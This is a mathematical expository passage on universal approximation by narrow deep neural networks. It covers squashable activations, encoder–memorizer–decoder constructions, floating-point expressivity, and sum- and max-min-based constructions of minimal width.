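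ReLU can produce a ramp instead. The difference ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx) is exactly 0 up to x = −1/k and exactly 1 from x = 0. If two neurons side by side are too many, two layers of one neuron each give a similar ramp,

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(kx)),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/k. Park and colleagues use this formula with k = 1 to clip numbers to the range from 0 to 1.

In both cases a narrow band requires a large weight, and Kong and colleagues point out that large weights make training unstable. The ramp also discards information, since it maps every input to its left to 0 and every input to its right to 1.

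### Squashable activations

Shin and colleagues describe a large class of activations that can do both jobs without a partner. They call an activation σ *squashable* if it meets two conditions:

- At some point z, σ is continuously differentiable and its slope σ′(z) is not zero.
- σ is continuous, and for every compact set K of real numbers and all ε, ζ > 0 there is a σ network ρ of width 1 that is within ε of the step on K except between −ζ and ζ, is strictly increasing on K, and takes values between 0 and 1 there.

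The first condition lets a neuron copy a number, and the second lets a chain of neurons test which side of the cut a number is on. Since ρ is strictly increasing, the chain keeps different inputs distinct and in order. It pushes the numbers on each side of the cut into a tight cluster, but a later layer can in principle spread them out again. The test can therefore overwrite the coordinate it tests, whereas the construction with exact steps needed a separate neuron for the bit.

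**Copying a number.** A curve with a non-zero slope looks like a straight line under enough magnification. Kidger and Lyons turn this into a neuron that imitates the identity. The formula is a difference quotient like the one Leshno and colleagues used to extract powers of x:

I_h(x) = [σ(z + hx) − σ(z)] / (h·σ′(z)).

By the mean value theorem, the numerator equals hx·σ′(ξ) for some ξ between z and z + hx. The error is therefore

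|I_h(x) − x| = |x|·|σ′(ξ) − σ′(z)| / |σ′(z)|.

As h shrinks, ξ approaches z and the error goes to zero, uniformly over any bounded range of x. For the standard sigmoid at z = 0, where the slope is 1/4, a neuron with h = 0.1 copies every number between −1 and 1 with an error below 0.001. The scaling needs no extra layers because the affine maps on either side of the neuron can include it. Kidger and Lyons think of such neurons as "registers", like the storage slots of a computer.

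Smoothness at one point is sufficient for a neuron to copy numbers, but not necessary. One example is the activation sin(x) + w(x)·e^(−x), where w is bounded and continuous but differentiable nowhere. For large positive x, the second term approaches zero and leaves the sine, so a neuron whose inputs lie in that range can copy numbers too.

**Testing by repetition.** The second condition follows from the existence of an S-shaped curve. Suppose a width-1 network computes a strictly increasing function S on an interval [a, b], whose graph lies below the line joining its endpoints until some point c and above it afterwards. After a change of scale, this line is y = x, so a, c and b are fixed points, meaning that S maps each to itself.

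Applying S repeatedly to a number x between c and b gives an increasing sequence, since the curve is above the diagonal there. The sequence can never pass b, because S is increasing and S(b) = b. It therefore has a limit, which by continuity is a fixed point, and the only fixed point above c is b. In the same way, the sequence starting from any number between a and c converges down to a. Enough repetitions, followed by a rescaling of [a, b] to [0, 1], give a function close to a step at c. This function is still strictly increasing, since each application of S preserves order.

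The same number of repetitions works for all inputs outside the band, because once the two points at distance ζ from c are close enough to the ends, every point farther from c is even closer to an end.

The activation σ(x) = x² shows how this works in numbers. It has no S-shape of its own on [0, 1], but two layers of one neuron each can compute

S(x) = 1 − (1 − x²)² = 2x² − x⁴,

which increases strictly on [0, 1] and has fixed points at 0, about 0.618, and 1. Starting from three inputs, repeated application gives:

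| Rounds | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.628 | Start at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.641 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.671 | 0.936 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.737 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

Near the cut, each round multiplies the distance from 0.618 by about 1.53, the slope of S there. The band therefore shrinks by a constant factor each round, while the weights stay at size 1. This chain uses many layers with small weights to produce the narrow band that a steep sigmoid produces in one layer with a large weight.

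The claim that no information is lost holds only in exact arithmetic. After nine rounds, a computer that stores about sixteen digits would round both 0.7 and 0.75 to exactly 1.

### What qualifies

The formula for x² is a case of a more general recipe. Rescale an increasing stretch of the activation to get a function ψ with ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1, and form

S(x) = 1 − ψ(1 − ψ(x)).

The slope of S at both ends is ψ′(0)·ψ′(1). If this product is below 1, the curve starts below the diagonal and finishes above it, as an S-shape requires. For the exponential function on the stretch from 0 to 3, the product is about 0.5. Shin and colleagues use this recipe, together with simpler arguments for activations that already have an S-shape, to show that the following are squashable:

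- Every analytic function that is not affine. An analytic function is one that equals a power series around each point, such as the sigmoid, tanh, the sine, the exponential and polynomials.
- Leaky ReLU, which is x for positive inputs and αx for negative ones, with α between 0 and 1. The recipe gives a curve with slopes α, 1 and α in turn, so it is steepest in the middle.
- Hardswish, which is 0 up to −3, x(x + 3)/6 from −3 to 3, and x after that. At 3 its slope drops from 1.5 to 1. Under magnification, any corner with two different slopes of the same sign looks like that of a leaky ReLU, up to reflection and scaling, so the same argument works.

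Polynomials qualify even though they fail in networks with one hidden layer.

ReLU cannot play the part of the step. If a width-1 ReLU network is strictly increasing on an interval, the inputs to its neurons stay out of the flat half of ReLU there, so its graph is a straight line and cannot resemble a step. ReLU networks can still build ramps, but they need another neuron to store the information that the ramp discards.

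Conversely, other activations can imitate ReLU. In *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025) prove that leaky ReLU and four other common variants can approximate ReLU. One of them is Softplus, log(1 + e^x). Evaluating it at kx and dividing by k gives a function within 0.7/k of ReLU. Leaky ReLU approximates ReLU when applied repeatedly. With α = 0.1, three layers in a row multiply negative numbers by 0.001 and leave positive ones unchanged. Constructions that use only ReLU therefore also work with these activations at the same width.

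### Keeping errors small through many layers

Each imitation of the identity is slightly wrong, and a deep network may use it thousands of times. The proofs therefore fix the ideal network first, with all its layers, and then set how accurate each imitation must be.

Let E_i be the largest error after layer i, let δ_i be the error that the imitations in layer i introduce, and let ω_i be the modulus of continuity of the ideal layer, which limits how far it can spread two nearby inputs apart. Then

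E_i ≤ ω_i(E_{i−1}) + δ_i.

The tolerances are found by working backwards from the last layer. Suppose the final error may be at most 0.01 and each layer at most doubles the difference between two inputs. If the last layer introduces up to 0.005 itself, the error it receives must be at most 0.0025, since doubling can turn that into the other 0.005. The same calculation, with 0.0025 as the target, gives the tolerances for the layer before. After finitely many steps, every layer has a positive tolerance. A small enough h meets all of them, and since h changes only the weights, the network gets no deeper.

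Kidger and Lyons, Park and colleagues, and Shin and colleagues rely on versions of this argument. It requires each layer to be uniformly continuous on the range of values it receives. Because a small error can push a value outside the original range, the imitations have to be accurate on a slightly larger range.

The argument is less reassuring in practice. If ten layers each double the incoming error and introduce δ, the total is 1,023δ, so δ = 0.000009 is enough for a final error of 0.01. With a hundred such layers, δ would have to be below 10^(−32), which requires far more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides. Error grows much more slowly through layers that only copy, because their errors add up instead of doubling.

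The argument fails for an exact step. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close, but their outputs still differ by 1, so no tolerance for the incoming error is small enough to keep the output error small.

### The transition band

A continuous substitute for the step has to pass through all the values between 0 and 1. In the example with four intervals, the first stage moves [0, 0.25] to location 2 by replacing x with

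ReLU(x − b) + 2b,

where b is 1 on the piece and 0 outside it. With a continuous activation, b falls gradually from 1 to 0 as x crosses a thin band around 0.25. An input in the band with b = 0.3 ends up at about 0.6. That lies inside the third piece, [0.5, 0.75], so a later stage moves it to the location for the third piece, and the network outputs the value of f at 0.625 instead of a value near f(0.25).

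For the target 4x(1 − x), the error is limited because the values at 0.25 and 0.625 are close, at 0.75 and 0.9375. The error could be much larger for another continuous target, such as one that is 0 around 0.25 and 1,000 around 0.625.

A thinner band affects fewer inputs but doesn't prevent the problem. The stage sends points on one side of the band to 2 and leaves those on the other side near 0.25. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous map that does this must send at least one input in the band to each position in between, including positions inside all three later pieces.

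These mistakes have little effect on the L^p error when the bands are thin. If the error in the bands is at most M and they occupy a volume V, they add at most M^p·V to the integral of the p-th power of the error, which goes to zero with V provided M stays bounded. For targets with values between 0 and 1, Shin and colleagues build networks whose outputs stay in the same range, so no coordinate is off by more than 1. But a single badly misplaced point keeps the uniform error large, however thin the band.

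How thin the bands must be depends strongly on the number of inputs. If they fill a fraction q of each axis, a point avoids all of them with probability (1 − q)^n, so they cover 1 − (1 − q)^n of the cube. For bands that fill 1% of each axis:

| Inputs n | Share of the cube in some band |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 63% |

With a hundred inputs, then, most of the cube is near the edge of a piece in at least one coordinate. For the bands to fill only 1% of the cube, they can fill only about 0.01% of each axis. If each axis has 100 intervals, a single band is one millionth wide, and a sigmoid needs a slope factor of about nine million to be within 0.01 of the step outside the band. The repeated map for x² could do the same with weights of size 1, but each test would take about 36 rounds of two layers.

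Shin and colleagues choose the bands in their proof by trimming a fraction γ from each side of every interval, with γ no larger than ε^p/(3nm). For a hundred inputs, one output, p = 2 and ε = 0.1, γ is at most about 0.00003. A small enough γ always exists, so the theorem holds in every dimension.

The construction for the cube achieves uniform approximation because exact steps have no transition band. Networks with only continuous activations can also achieve it, for example by keeping the input intact while separate neurons build up the output.

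## Packing the whole input into a single number

By the end of the relocation stages, the network has replaced the input with a number that identifies the piece containing it. Park and colleagues produce such a number more directly. They write each coordinate in binary, keep the first few digits, and join the digits of all the coordinates into one number, which encodes the piece's location.

The network has three parts that run in sequence. An *encoder* turns the input into a single number, its code. A *memorizer* replaces this with a code for the target value, and a *decoder* unpacks the new code into m outputs. With ReLU and step neurons, the parts have widths n + 1, 2 and m, so the whole network has width max(n + 1, m).

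### The three parts

Suppose that all inputs and target values lie between 0 and 1, which rescaling can arrange. Let q_K(x) be x rounded down to K binary digits, meaning the largest multiple of 2^(−K) that is no larger than x. The exception is x = 1, which becomes 1 − 2^(−K), so that K digits after the point are always enough. The encoder computes

encode_K(x) = q_K(x_1) + 2^(−K)·q_K(x_2) + ⋯ + 2^(−(n−1)K)·q_K(x_n).

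Multiplying a number by 2^(−K) moves its binary digits K places to the right. Each coordinate therefore gets its own block of K digits, and the code has nK digits.

The memorizer maps each code to the packed target value at the rounded point:

memorize(encode_K(x)) = encode_M(f(q_K(x))),

where q_K rounds every coordinate and M is the number of digits for each output. Since there are only 2^(nK) input codes, the memorizer is a finite table. The decoder then splits its code into m blocks of M digits, one for each output.

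Together the three parts compute q_M(f(q_K(x))). Rounding the input moves each coordinate by at most 2^(−K), which changes the target value by at most ω(2^(−K)), if ω measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Rounding the output adds at most 2^(−M). The error in each output is therefore at most

ω(2^(−K)) + 2^(−M),

and since this bound holds at every point of the cube, the approximation is uniform.

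### An example with two inputs

Take the target f(x_1, x_2) = x_1·x_2, with K = 2 and M = 3, and the input (0.80, 0.30).

| Quantity | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, rounded | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Second coordinate, rounded | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Code from the encoder | 0.1101 | 0.8125 |
| Target at the rounded point | 0.0011 | 0.1875 |
| Code from the memorizer | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Output | 0.001 | 0.125 |

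With a single output, the decoder has nothing to unpack. The true value is 0.24, so the error is 0.115. Rounding the input contributes 0.0525 and rounding the output contributes 0.0625.

For this target ω(r) = 2r − r², and the error bound is 0.4375 + 0.125 = 0.5625. At the input (1, 1) the output is 0.5 instead of 1, so the error is 0.5, close to the bound. Eight digits per input and nine for the output guarantee an error below 0.01, and the memorizer's table then has 65,536 entries.

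The table's values can jump between neighbouring codes even though the target is smooth. The code 0.1011 stands for the point (0.5, 0.75), where the product is 0.375. The next code, 0.1100, stands for (0.75, 0), where the product is 0. Neighbouring codes can belong to distant points, so the memorizer has to treat the table as an arbitrary list.

### Building the parts from neurons

The encoder rounds one coordinate at a time by relocating points on a line. Each stage moves all the points in one interval of length 2^(−K) to the interval's left endpoint. That endpoint belongs to no other interval, so later stages do not move it, and the network needs no locations outside the cube. The network has width n + 1 because n neurons hold the coordinates and one more runs the tests. The weighted sum that joins the digits is an affine map and needs no additional neurons.

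The memorizer is a piecewise linear function that passes through every entry in the table, like the readout for relocation but without the neuron that carried z. Park and colleagues go through the breakpoints from left to right and use the fact that, for a < b,

ReLU(ReLU(z − a) − (b − a)) = ReLU(z − b).

Each term can be computed from the one before, so z is no longer needed. One neuron for the current term and one for the running sum are enough.

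The decoder repeats a single operation, which splits a code c into

q_M(c) and 2^M·(c − q_M(c)).

The first number is the leading block of digits, and the second is the rest of the code, shifted to the front. Suppose M = 2 and c = 0.110110 in binary, which packs the three outputs 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. The first split gives 0.11 and 0.0110, and splitting 0.0110 gives 0.01 and 0.10. Two splits produce all three outputs because the remainder after the second split is the last output. In general, m − 1 splits are enough, and the decoder never holds more than m numbers. If it extracted the last block separately, it would need an extra neuron for an empty remainder.

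The function q_M has jumps, but the decoder can build it from ReLU ramps because it receives only finitely many codes, at least 2^(−mM) apart, and the ramps can rise in the gaps between them. The memorizer can use ramps for the same reason. Only the encoder needs step neurons, since its inputs fill the whole cube and leave no gaps.

### Why the widths don't add up

The three parts run in sequence, so the network is as wide as its widest part. Only one number passes from each part to the next, and the n neurons that held the input can be reused once the encoder has produced the code. Keeping the input through every layer would need about n + m neurons per layer. Packing reduces the width from 200 to 101 for 100 inputs and 100 outputs, but it makes no difference for 1,000 inputs and one output, where the width is 1,001 either way.

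With ReLU alone, steep ramps have to replace the encoder's jumps, and inputs in the transition bands get wrong codes. Park and colleagues still obtain L^p approximation at width max(n + 1, m), even for targets on all of n-dimensional space. Their encoder gives every input outside the cube the same code, which the memorizer maps to zero. For other continuous, non-polynomial activations with a non-zero slope somewhere, they add one neuron to each part, which raises the width to max(n + 2, m + 1).

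### Encoders and decoders without binary digits

ReLU networks need one fewer neuron when the inputs come from a compact set. In *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain*, Kim, Min and Park (2023) build an encoder of width max(n, 2) from a map that leaves points on one side of a hyperplane where they are and slides points on the other side along a fixed direction until they reach the hyperplane. For example, if the hyperplane is the line x_1 = 0.5 and the direction is (1, 1), the point (0.2, 0.3) slides to (0.5, 0.6).

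The move takes n neurons. One measures a point's position relative to the hyperplane, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The others copy the n − 1 coordinates that the slide does not change. ReLU copies a number only if it is not negative, so the network first adds a constant to each of these coordinates. A single constant can make them nonnegative for every point in a compact set, but not for every point in the whole space.

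The proof cuts small pieces off the cube one at a time, slides most of each piece onto the cut, and squeezes that part to a single point. It then projects all the points onto a line in a direction that keeps them distinct. Because the map is continuous, a thin part of each piece is not squeezed to its point, so the theorem is about L^p approximation. The full network has width max(n, m, 2), which matches the lower bound.

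Shin and colleagues reach the same width with squashable activations, and their decoder is a curve. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians discovered continuous curves that pass through every point of a square. A ReLU network cannot trace such a curve because its graph is made of finitely many straight pieces and has finite length, but approximation only requires a curve that comes close to every point. A *δ-filling curve* of the cube [0, 1]^m is a continuous curve that passes within distance δ of every point in the cube.

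In the plane, a rapid zigzag is enough. As z runs from 0 to 1, the first coordinate equals z and the second sweeps up or down once in each tenth of the interval. Every point of the square is then within 0.1 of the curve in each coordinate. For a third dimension, the new coordinate must sweep once for each of the 100 small squares that the first two coordinates visit. Each added dimension multiplies the number of sweeps by ten.

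This decoder has width m because the code z also serves as the first output. Park and colleagues save the same neuron by using the last remainder as the last output.

The encoder must give each small box of inputs a value of z at which the curve passes near the target. Shin and colleagues first merge the input coordinates two at a time. For example, if three columns of boxes all have heights between 0 and 1, raising the second column by 2 and the third by 4 leaves no two boxes at the same height. The height alone then identifies the box, so the network can drop the other coordinate. This is like joining digits, with the column number in front. Repeating the merge turns all the boxes into disjoint intervals on a line, and a network of width 2 sends each interval to its place on the curve.

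### A middle layer with one neuron

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then expands it again, usually to reproduce the input. Rochau and colleagues carry out the coding scheme with leaky ReLU at width max(n, m, 2). Since the scheme passes through a single number, it follows that, for d at least 2, autoencoders of width at most d with one neuron in the middle can approximate every L^p function from d-dimensional space to itself on any compact set.

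One of these functions is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. So an autoencoder with a thousand inputs and a single middle neuron can reproduce nearly all of them as accurately as desired. The corollary shows that the number of neurons in the middle layer does not by itself determine how much a network compresses its input, because one real number can have any number of digits.

The amount of information a neuron can carry depends on how many of its values the next layer can distinguish. If a disturbance lowers the code in the two-input example from 0.8125 to 0.75, its binary digits change from 0.1101 to 0.1100, and the second coordinate decodes to 0 instead of 0.25. To carry d coordinates with K digits each, a single neuron has to be accurate to about 2^(−dK), while d neurons each need to be accurate only to about 2^(−K), although the total is dK bits in both cases. A one-neuron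 layer with noise of one part in a thousand can reliably pass on only about ten bits.

Even with exact arithmetic, a continuous encoder must give the same code to some inputs that are far apart. The square [0, 1]² contains a circle of diameter 1. As a pair of opposite points on this circle rotates half a turn, the two points swap places, so the difference between their codes changes sign. By the intermediate value theorem, the difference is zero at some position along the way. The decoder returns the same output for both points at that position, and they are 1 apart, so its error is at least 1/2 for one of them.

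A network with only continuous activations therefore cannot reproduce its input uniformly through one middle neuron, although it can in L^p. This argument does not apply to activations with jumps. For example, the floor-function networks of Rochau and colleagues need only width max(3, n, m) if the other activations are squashable.

### How much fits in a computer's number

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has three values per pixel and so 150,528 in all. At 8 bits each, the encoder would have to store 1,204,224 bits in one number. The usual formats are nowhere near large enough:

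| Format | Significant bits | 8-bit values that fit |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1 |
| Half precision | 11 | 1 |
| Single precision | 24 | 3 |
| Double precision | 53 | 6 |

At six values per number, the middle layer would need 25,088 double-precision neurons. A code that also used the sign and the exponent could fit more into each number, but a double-precision number has only 64 bits, so no code can distinguish all possible images with fewer than 18,816 such numbers.

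Even ten inputs can exceed this limit. With two decimal places each, they have 10^20 combinations, while 64 bits have only about 1.8 × 10^19 different patterns. The corollary about one-neuron autoencoders therefore holds for real numbers but fails on a computer once the input has a moderate number of coordinates.

The loss becomes visible when the decoder subtracts the leading digits and magnifies the rest. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, give a small example of the same problem. In exact arithmetic the expression

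(1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1)

equals 1. If δ is small enough, the computer rounds 1 + δ to 1 and the result is 0. Once rounding has removed the low digits, magnification cannot bring them back.

An image classifier with 1,000 classes needs only ten bits for its answer, so it doesn't have to preserve every image. The encoder of Park, Yun and their colleagues packs all the digits because it does not depend on the target, and only the memorizer separates the digits that matter from those that don't.

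### Universal approximation in floating-point arithmetic

Although packing fails, universal approximation itself survives. The 2024 paper proves it for both ReLU and step networks in which every input, weight and operation is in floating point, including the formats in the table. For every continuous f on the cube and every ε > 0, some network F satisfies

|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x) − round(f(x))| + ε

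at every floating-point input x, where round(f(x)) is the floating-point number nearest to f(x). The first term is unavoidable, since the output is itself a floating-point number. Instead of packing digits, the construction adds up functions that each respond to one small cube. It needs about as many parameters as the corresponding constructions in exact arithmetic.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove the stronger result that for any function on [−1, 1]^n, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network that gives the correctly rounded value at every floating-point input. The result holds for ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and most other common activations. This is possible because the cube contains only finitely many floating-point inputs, so the network only has to reproduce a finite table.

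The interval from −1 to 1 contains 30,721 different half-precision numbers, so a table covering every pair of inputs has about 944 million entries. A network that can reproduce any such table needs roughly one parameter per entry, since fewer parameters would have too few settings to cover all the tables.

Hwang and colleagues could not simply round the weights in an existing proof. One earlier construction computes the smaller of two numbers as (x + y − |x − y|)/2. In double precision with x = 1 and y = 2^(−60), both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the formula gives 0 instead of y. Other proofs multiply by constants that can exceed the largest floating-point number.

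Rounding errors can also help. The theorem holds even for the identity activation, although in exact arithmetic a network with that activation can only compute an affine function. For example, a network can add 2^50 to its input in one layer and subtract it in the next. Near 2^50, double-precision numbers are 0.25 apart, so the sum rounds to a multiple of 0.25. The network turns 0.80 into 0.75 and 0.30 into 0.25, as the encoder did in the example with K = 2. Its graph is a staircase, although neither layer contains a step neuron. Hwang and colleagues conclude that programs using only floating-point addition and multiplication, without branches or loops, can reproduce every halting program that takes finite floating-point numbers and returns finite or infinite ones.

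These proofs assume that the computer adds up each weighted sum from left to right and rounds the activation correctly. Graphics processors often add in a different order, which can change the result, and software for functions such as tanh is usually slightly inaccurate. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that four layers are enough to represent every function exactly on a wide range of floating-point inputs, for any fixed order of addition and for activations with small errors.

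Their main condition is that the first layer must give different outputs for any two different inputs, since later layers cannot separate inputs that the first layer has mapped to the same output. Cosine does not meet this condition when the range of inputs is wide enough. It is so flat near zero that 0 and the smallest positive floating-point number both give exactly 1, and a weight large enough to separate them would cause an overflow at the largest inputs.

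Like the classical theorem, the four-layer theorem fixes the depth and lets the width grow. The depth of the 2025 construction also does not depend on the target. Neither result gives a floating-point version of the fixed-width theorem.

Relocation comes closer, at least in the version that adds up its test results. Its moving stages only compare, copy and count. Floating-point subtraction always gives the correct sign of a difference, so the tests are correct, and each move adds two numbers, one of which is zero. In double precision, these stages make no errors as long as the location numbers stay below 2^53, and only the readout has to round.

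That limit allows about 9 × 10^15 separate locations. With ten inputs, dividing each axis into 40 slices already produces more boxes than that. Numbering the boxes instead of packing their coordinates saves no bits. But boxes with the same output value can share a location, so the number of locations needed then depends on how finely the network has to distinguish its outputs.

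## Keeping the input and adding up the output

Relocation and packing both replace the input with a label, and with continuous activations some inputs get the wrong label. In another family of proofs, the network keeps the input in every layer and approximates f by a sum of simple terms. In each layer, n neurons carry the coordinates of x, m neurons hold the sum so far, and any spare neurons compute the next term. A smaller ε requires more terms and so more layers.

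*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) calls the neurons that carry x *source channels* and those that hold the results *collation channels*. With both kinds of channel, a narrow network can run any finite list of smaller networks one after another and add up their outputs. If the smaller networks have width W, the whole network has width n + m + W. The proofs differ mainly in which smaller networks they add up, and so in W.

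The channels must also hold negative numbers. ReLU networks can again add a large constant to keep the values positive, and other activations can approximate the identity function.

### Turning a wide network on its side

A network with one hidden layer already computes a sum, with one term per neuron. Kidger and Lyons take such a network for each output and compute one of its neurons in each layer, so W = 1. *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width* (Hanin, 2017) used the same rearrangement earlier, for ReLU networks of width n + 2 with one output.

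The tent function, for example, equals

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 0.8, a network of width 3 computes it like this:

| Hidden layer | Input channel | New neuron | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | ReLU(−0.2) = 0 | 1.6 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.4 |

The output layer adds the last term, 2 × 0, and returns 0.4. The sum is always one term behind because a neuron cannot take input from another neuron in its own layer.

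Kidger and Lyons prove uniform approximation this way at width n + m + 1, for every continuous activation that is not a polynomial and has a continuous, non-zero derivative at some point. The proof allows half the permitted error for the wide network, which exists by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, and the other half for imperfect copying. In *Universal Approximation Theorem for Input-Connected Multilayer Perceptrons*, Ismailov (2026) credits Gripenberg with the first proof of universality with a bounded number of neurons in each layer. That earlier proof required the activation's second derivative to be continuous near some point and non-zero there.

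The transition bands do no harm here because an unfinished step only produces an output between two neighbouring levels. For example, the four-interval staircase for 4x(1 − x) rises from 0.4375 to 0.9375 at x = 0.25. If steep sigmoids replace the steps, an input at which the first sigmoid equals 0.7 gives an output of 0.4375 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7875. In the relocation network, such an input could land inside another piece, and every later test could then give a wrong result. Here the later neurons still receive the true x, so the unfinished step affects only its own term. With smaller pieces, the neighbouring levels are closer together, and a value between them is close to the target.

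### Why polynomials work in deep networks

Polynomial activations fail in the wide theorem because a single hidden layer limits the degree of the output. Extra layers remove that limit, but we must still show that a narrow network can reach every polynomial in the inputs, not just a few of high degree.

Two squaring neurons can multiply two numbers, since

a·b = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4.

Because the coordinates are available in every layer, the network can build a product such as x_1²·x_2·x_3 one multiplication at a time. It then adds the product to a running total and starts on the next one. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which extends Weierstrass's theorem to several variables, shows that sums of such products can approximate any continuous function on a compact set arbitrarily well.

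This uses n neurons for the input, m for the totals and two for multiplying, so the width is n + m + 2. For the activation x², Kidger and Lyons save one of these neurons. While the network computes the other outputs, the neuron for the last output's total is free to help with the multiplications. The last output has no spare neuron, so the network must hold its partial product and total in a single number.

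For example, we can compute the polynomial x + x³, with x between 1 and 2, by starting with x and dividing by x three times, which gives 1/x². Adding 1 and then multiplying by x three times gives x + x³. Besides x, we only need to store the current result at each stage. At x = 1.5, these results are 1.5, 0.444, 1.444 and 4.875.

Division requires 1/x, which the network can compute from squares with the infinite product

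1/x = (2 − x)·(1 + (1 − x)²)·(1 + (1 − x)⁴)·(1 + (1 − x)⁸)·⋯

for x between 0 and 2. At x = 1.5 the first four factors already give 0.6667. The network overwrites the stored x with 1/x and takes the reciprocal again when it needs x back. All this takes many layers, and Kidger and Lyons acknowledge that they are paying "a heavy price in depth" to save one neuron.

Other polynomials ρ can imitate the square. If ρ″(α) is not zero, then for small h the expression

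[ρ(α + hx) − 2ρ(α) + ρ(α − hx)] / (h²·ρ″(α))

is close to x². It takes two neurons instead of one. To avoid doubling the whole layer, Kidger and Lyons spread each layer of squares over n + m + 1 layers that square one number each, so only one neuron at a time needs a partner. The width is then n + m + 2 for every polynomial that is not affine.

If the slope ρ′(α) is zero and ρ″(α) is not, a single neuron approximates a parabola near α, and the width drops to n + m + 1. The activation x³ − x has such a point at 1/√3, but x³ has none, because its slope is zero only at 0, where its second derivative is also zero.

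### Adding one bump at a time

The sideways network takes its terms from the classical theorem, which doesn't specify them. Pu and colleagues construct each term explicitly as a bump, a function that is 1 on most of a small box and 0 outside it. Their ReLU networks have one output and width n + 4: n neurons carry the input, two compute the current bump, one adds up the positive terms, and one adds up the absolute values of the negative terms, so neither total is negative.

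Let the box run from a_k to b_k in coordinate k, and let δ be the width of a thin rim inside its faces. The bump's height h starts at 1. For each coordinate the network makes two cuts, first replacing h with

ReLU(h − ReLU(x_k − b_k + δ)/δ)

and then replacing the result with

ReLU(h − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x_k − a_k)/δ)).

The first cut subtracts a ramp that rises from 0 at b_k − δ to 1 at b_k, which removes everything beyond the upper face. The second cut subtracts a ramp that is 1 up to a_k and falls to 0 at a_k + δ, which removes everything below the lower face.

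For the square [0.2, 0.6] × [0.2, 0.6] with δ = 0.1, the point (0.4, 0.4) keeps height 1. The point (0.55, 0.4) is halfway up the ramp near the right edge, so it ends at 0.5. The point (0.55, 0.25) loses 0.5 in each coordinate and ends at 0.

The two cuts take four layers per coordinate. One more layer multiplies the height by the value for that box and adds the result to a total, so each box takes 4n + 1 layers. The network then reuses the bump neurons for the next box.

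The theorem covers every integrable function on n-dimensional space, including functions with jumps. It bounds the integral of the error, and the construction would not give uniform approximation. On a face that two boxes share, both bumps have height 0, so the output there is 0 however large the target is. Thin rims are enough to keep the integral small, but like the transition bands, they must be thinner when there are more inputs.

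With one input, overlapping neighbouring boxes by δ would repair the gaps, because one bump rises exactly as fast as the other falls. This fails with two inputs because, at the centre of the small square where four boxes overlap, each bump's height falls by 0.5 for each coordinate, so all four have height 0. Keeping the input prevents a bad value at one stage from causing errors at later stages, but the terms still have to add up to a good approximation.

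Kidger and Lyons improve this result to L^p approximation with m outputs on the whole space at width n + m + 1. They first approximate the target uniformly on a large box by some g, and then force the output to zero far from the box. Multiplying g by a cut-off function U, which is 1 on the box and 0 a little way outside it, would be the obvious method. An approximate multiplication could go badly wrong on an unbounded region, however, so they use

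min(max(g, cU), CU)

instead, where c is a negative lower limit for g on the box and C a positive upper limit. Where U = 1 this leaves g alone, and where U = 0 it gives exactly 0. ReLU networks can compute maxima and minima without error. To compute U the network finally does overwrite the input, which it no longer needs.

### Nested maxima and minima

Maxima can also replace the sum. Let y be the current output and ℓ(x) any affine function of the input. Then

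max(y, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) + ReLU(y − ℓ(x)).

Since the network carries x, the affine map before the activation can subtract ℓ(x) and the affine map after it can add ℓ(x) back. The whole calculation happens in the neuron that holds the output, so no spare neuron is needed and W = 0.

Hanin used this to show that ReLU networks of width n + 1 can approximate every continuous convex function on the cube, since such a function is close to a maximum of finitely many affine functions. Other continuous functions are close to a difference of two such maxima. To compute the difference, the network has to store the first maximum while it computes the second, and Hanin's construction for this has width n + 3.

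Hanin and Sellke avoid the extra storage by using minima as well, through the formula

min(y, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) − ReLU(ℓ(x) − y).

A *max-min string* of length L starts with an affine function ℓ_1. At each step j from 2 to L, it replaces the current value y with either max(y, ℓ_j) or min(y, ℓ_j). With m outputs, each ℓ_j has m components, and the maximum or minimum is taken separately for each component. Each replacement takes one hidden layer of width n + m.

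The string

min(max(min(2x, 2 − 2x), 2x − 2), 4 − 2x)

has length 4. On [0, 2] it has two peaks of height 1, at 0.5 and 1.5. At x = 1.3 the network starts with y = 2.6 and proceeds as follows:

| Hidden layer | Step | ReLU neuron | New y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum with 2 − 2x = −0.6 | ReLU(−0.6 − 2.6) = 0 | −0.6 − 0 = −0.6 |
| 2 | Maximum with 2x − 2 = 0.6 | ReLU(−0.6 − 0.6) = 0 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
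| 3 | Minimum with 4 − 2x = 1.4 | ReLU(1.4 − 0.6) = 0.8 | 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 |

The neurons in each layer are the one in the third column and one that carries x, so the width is 2.

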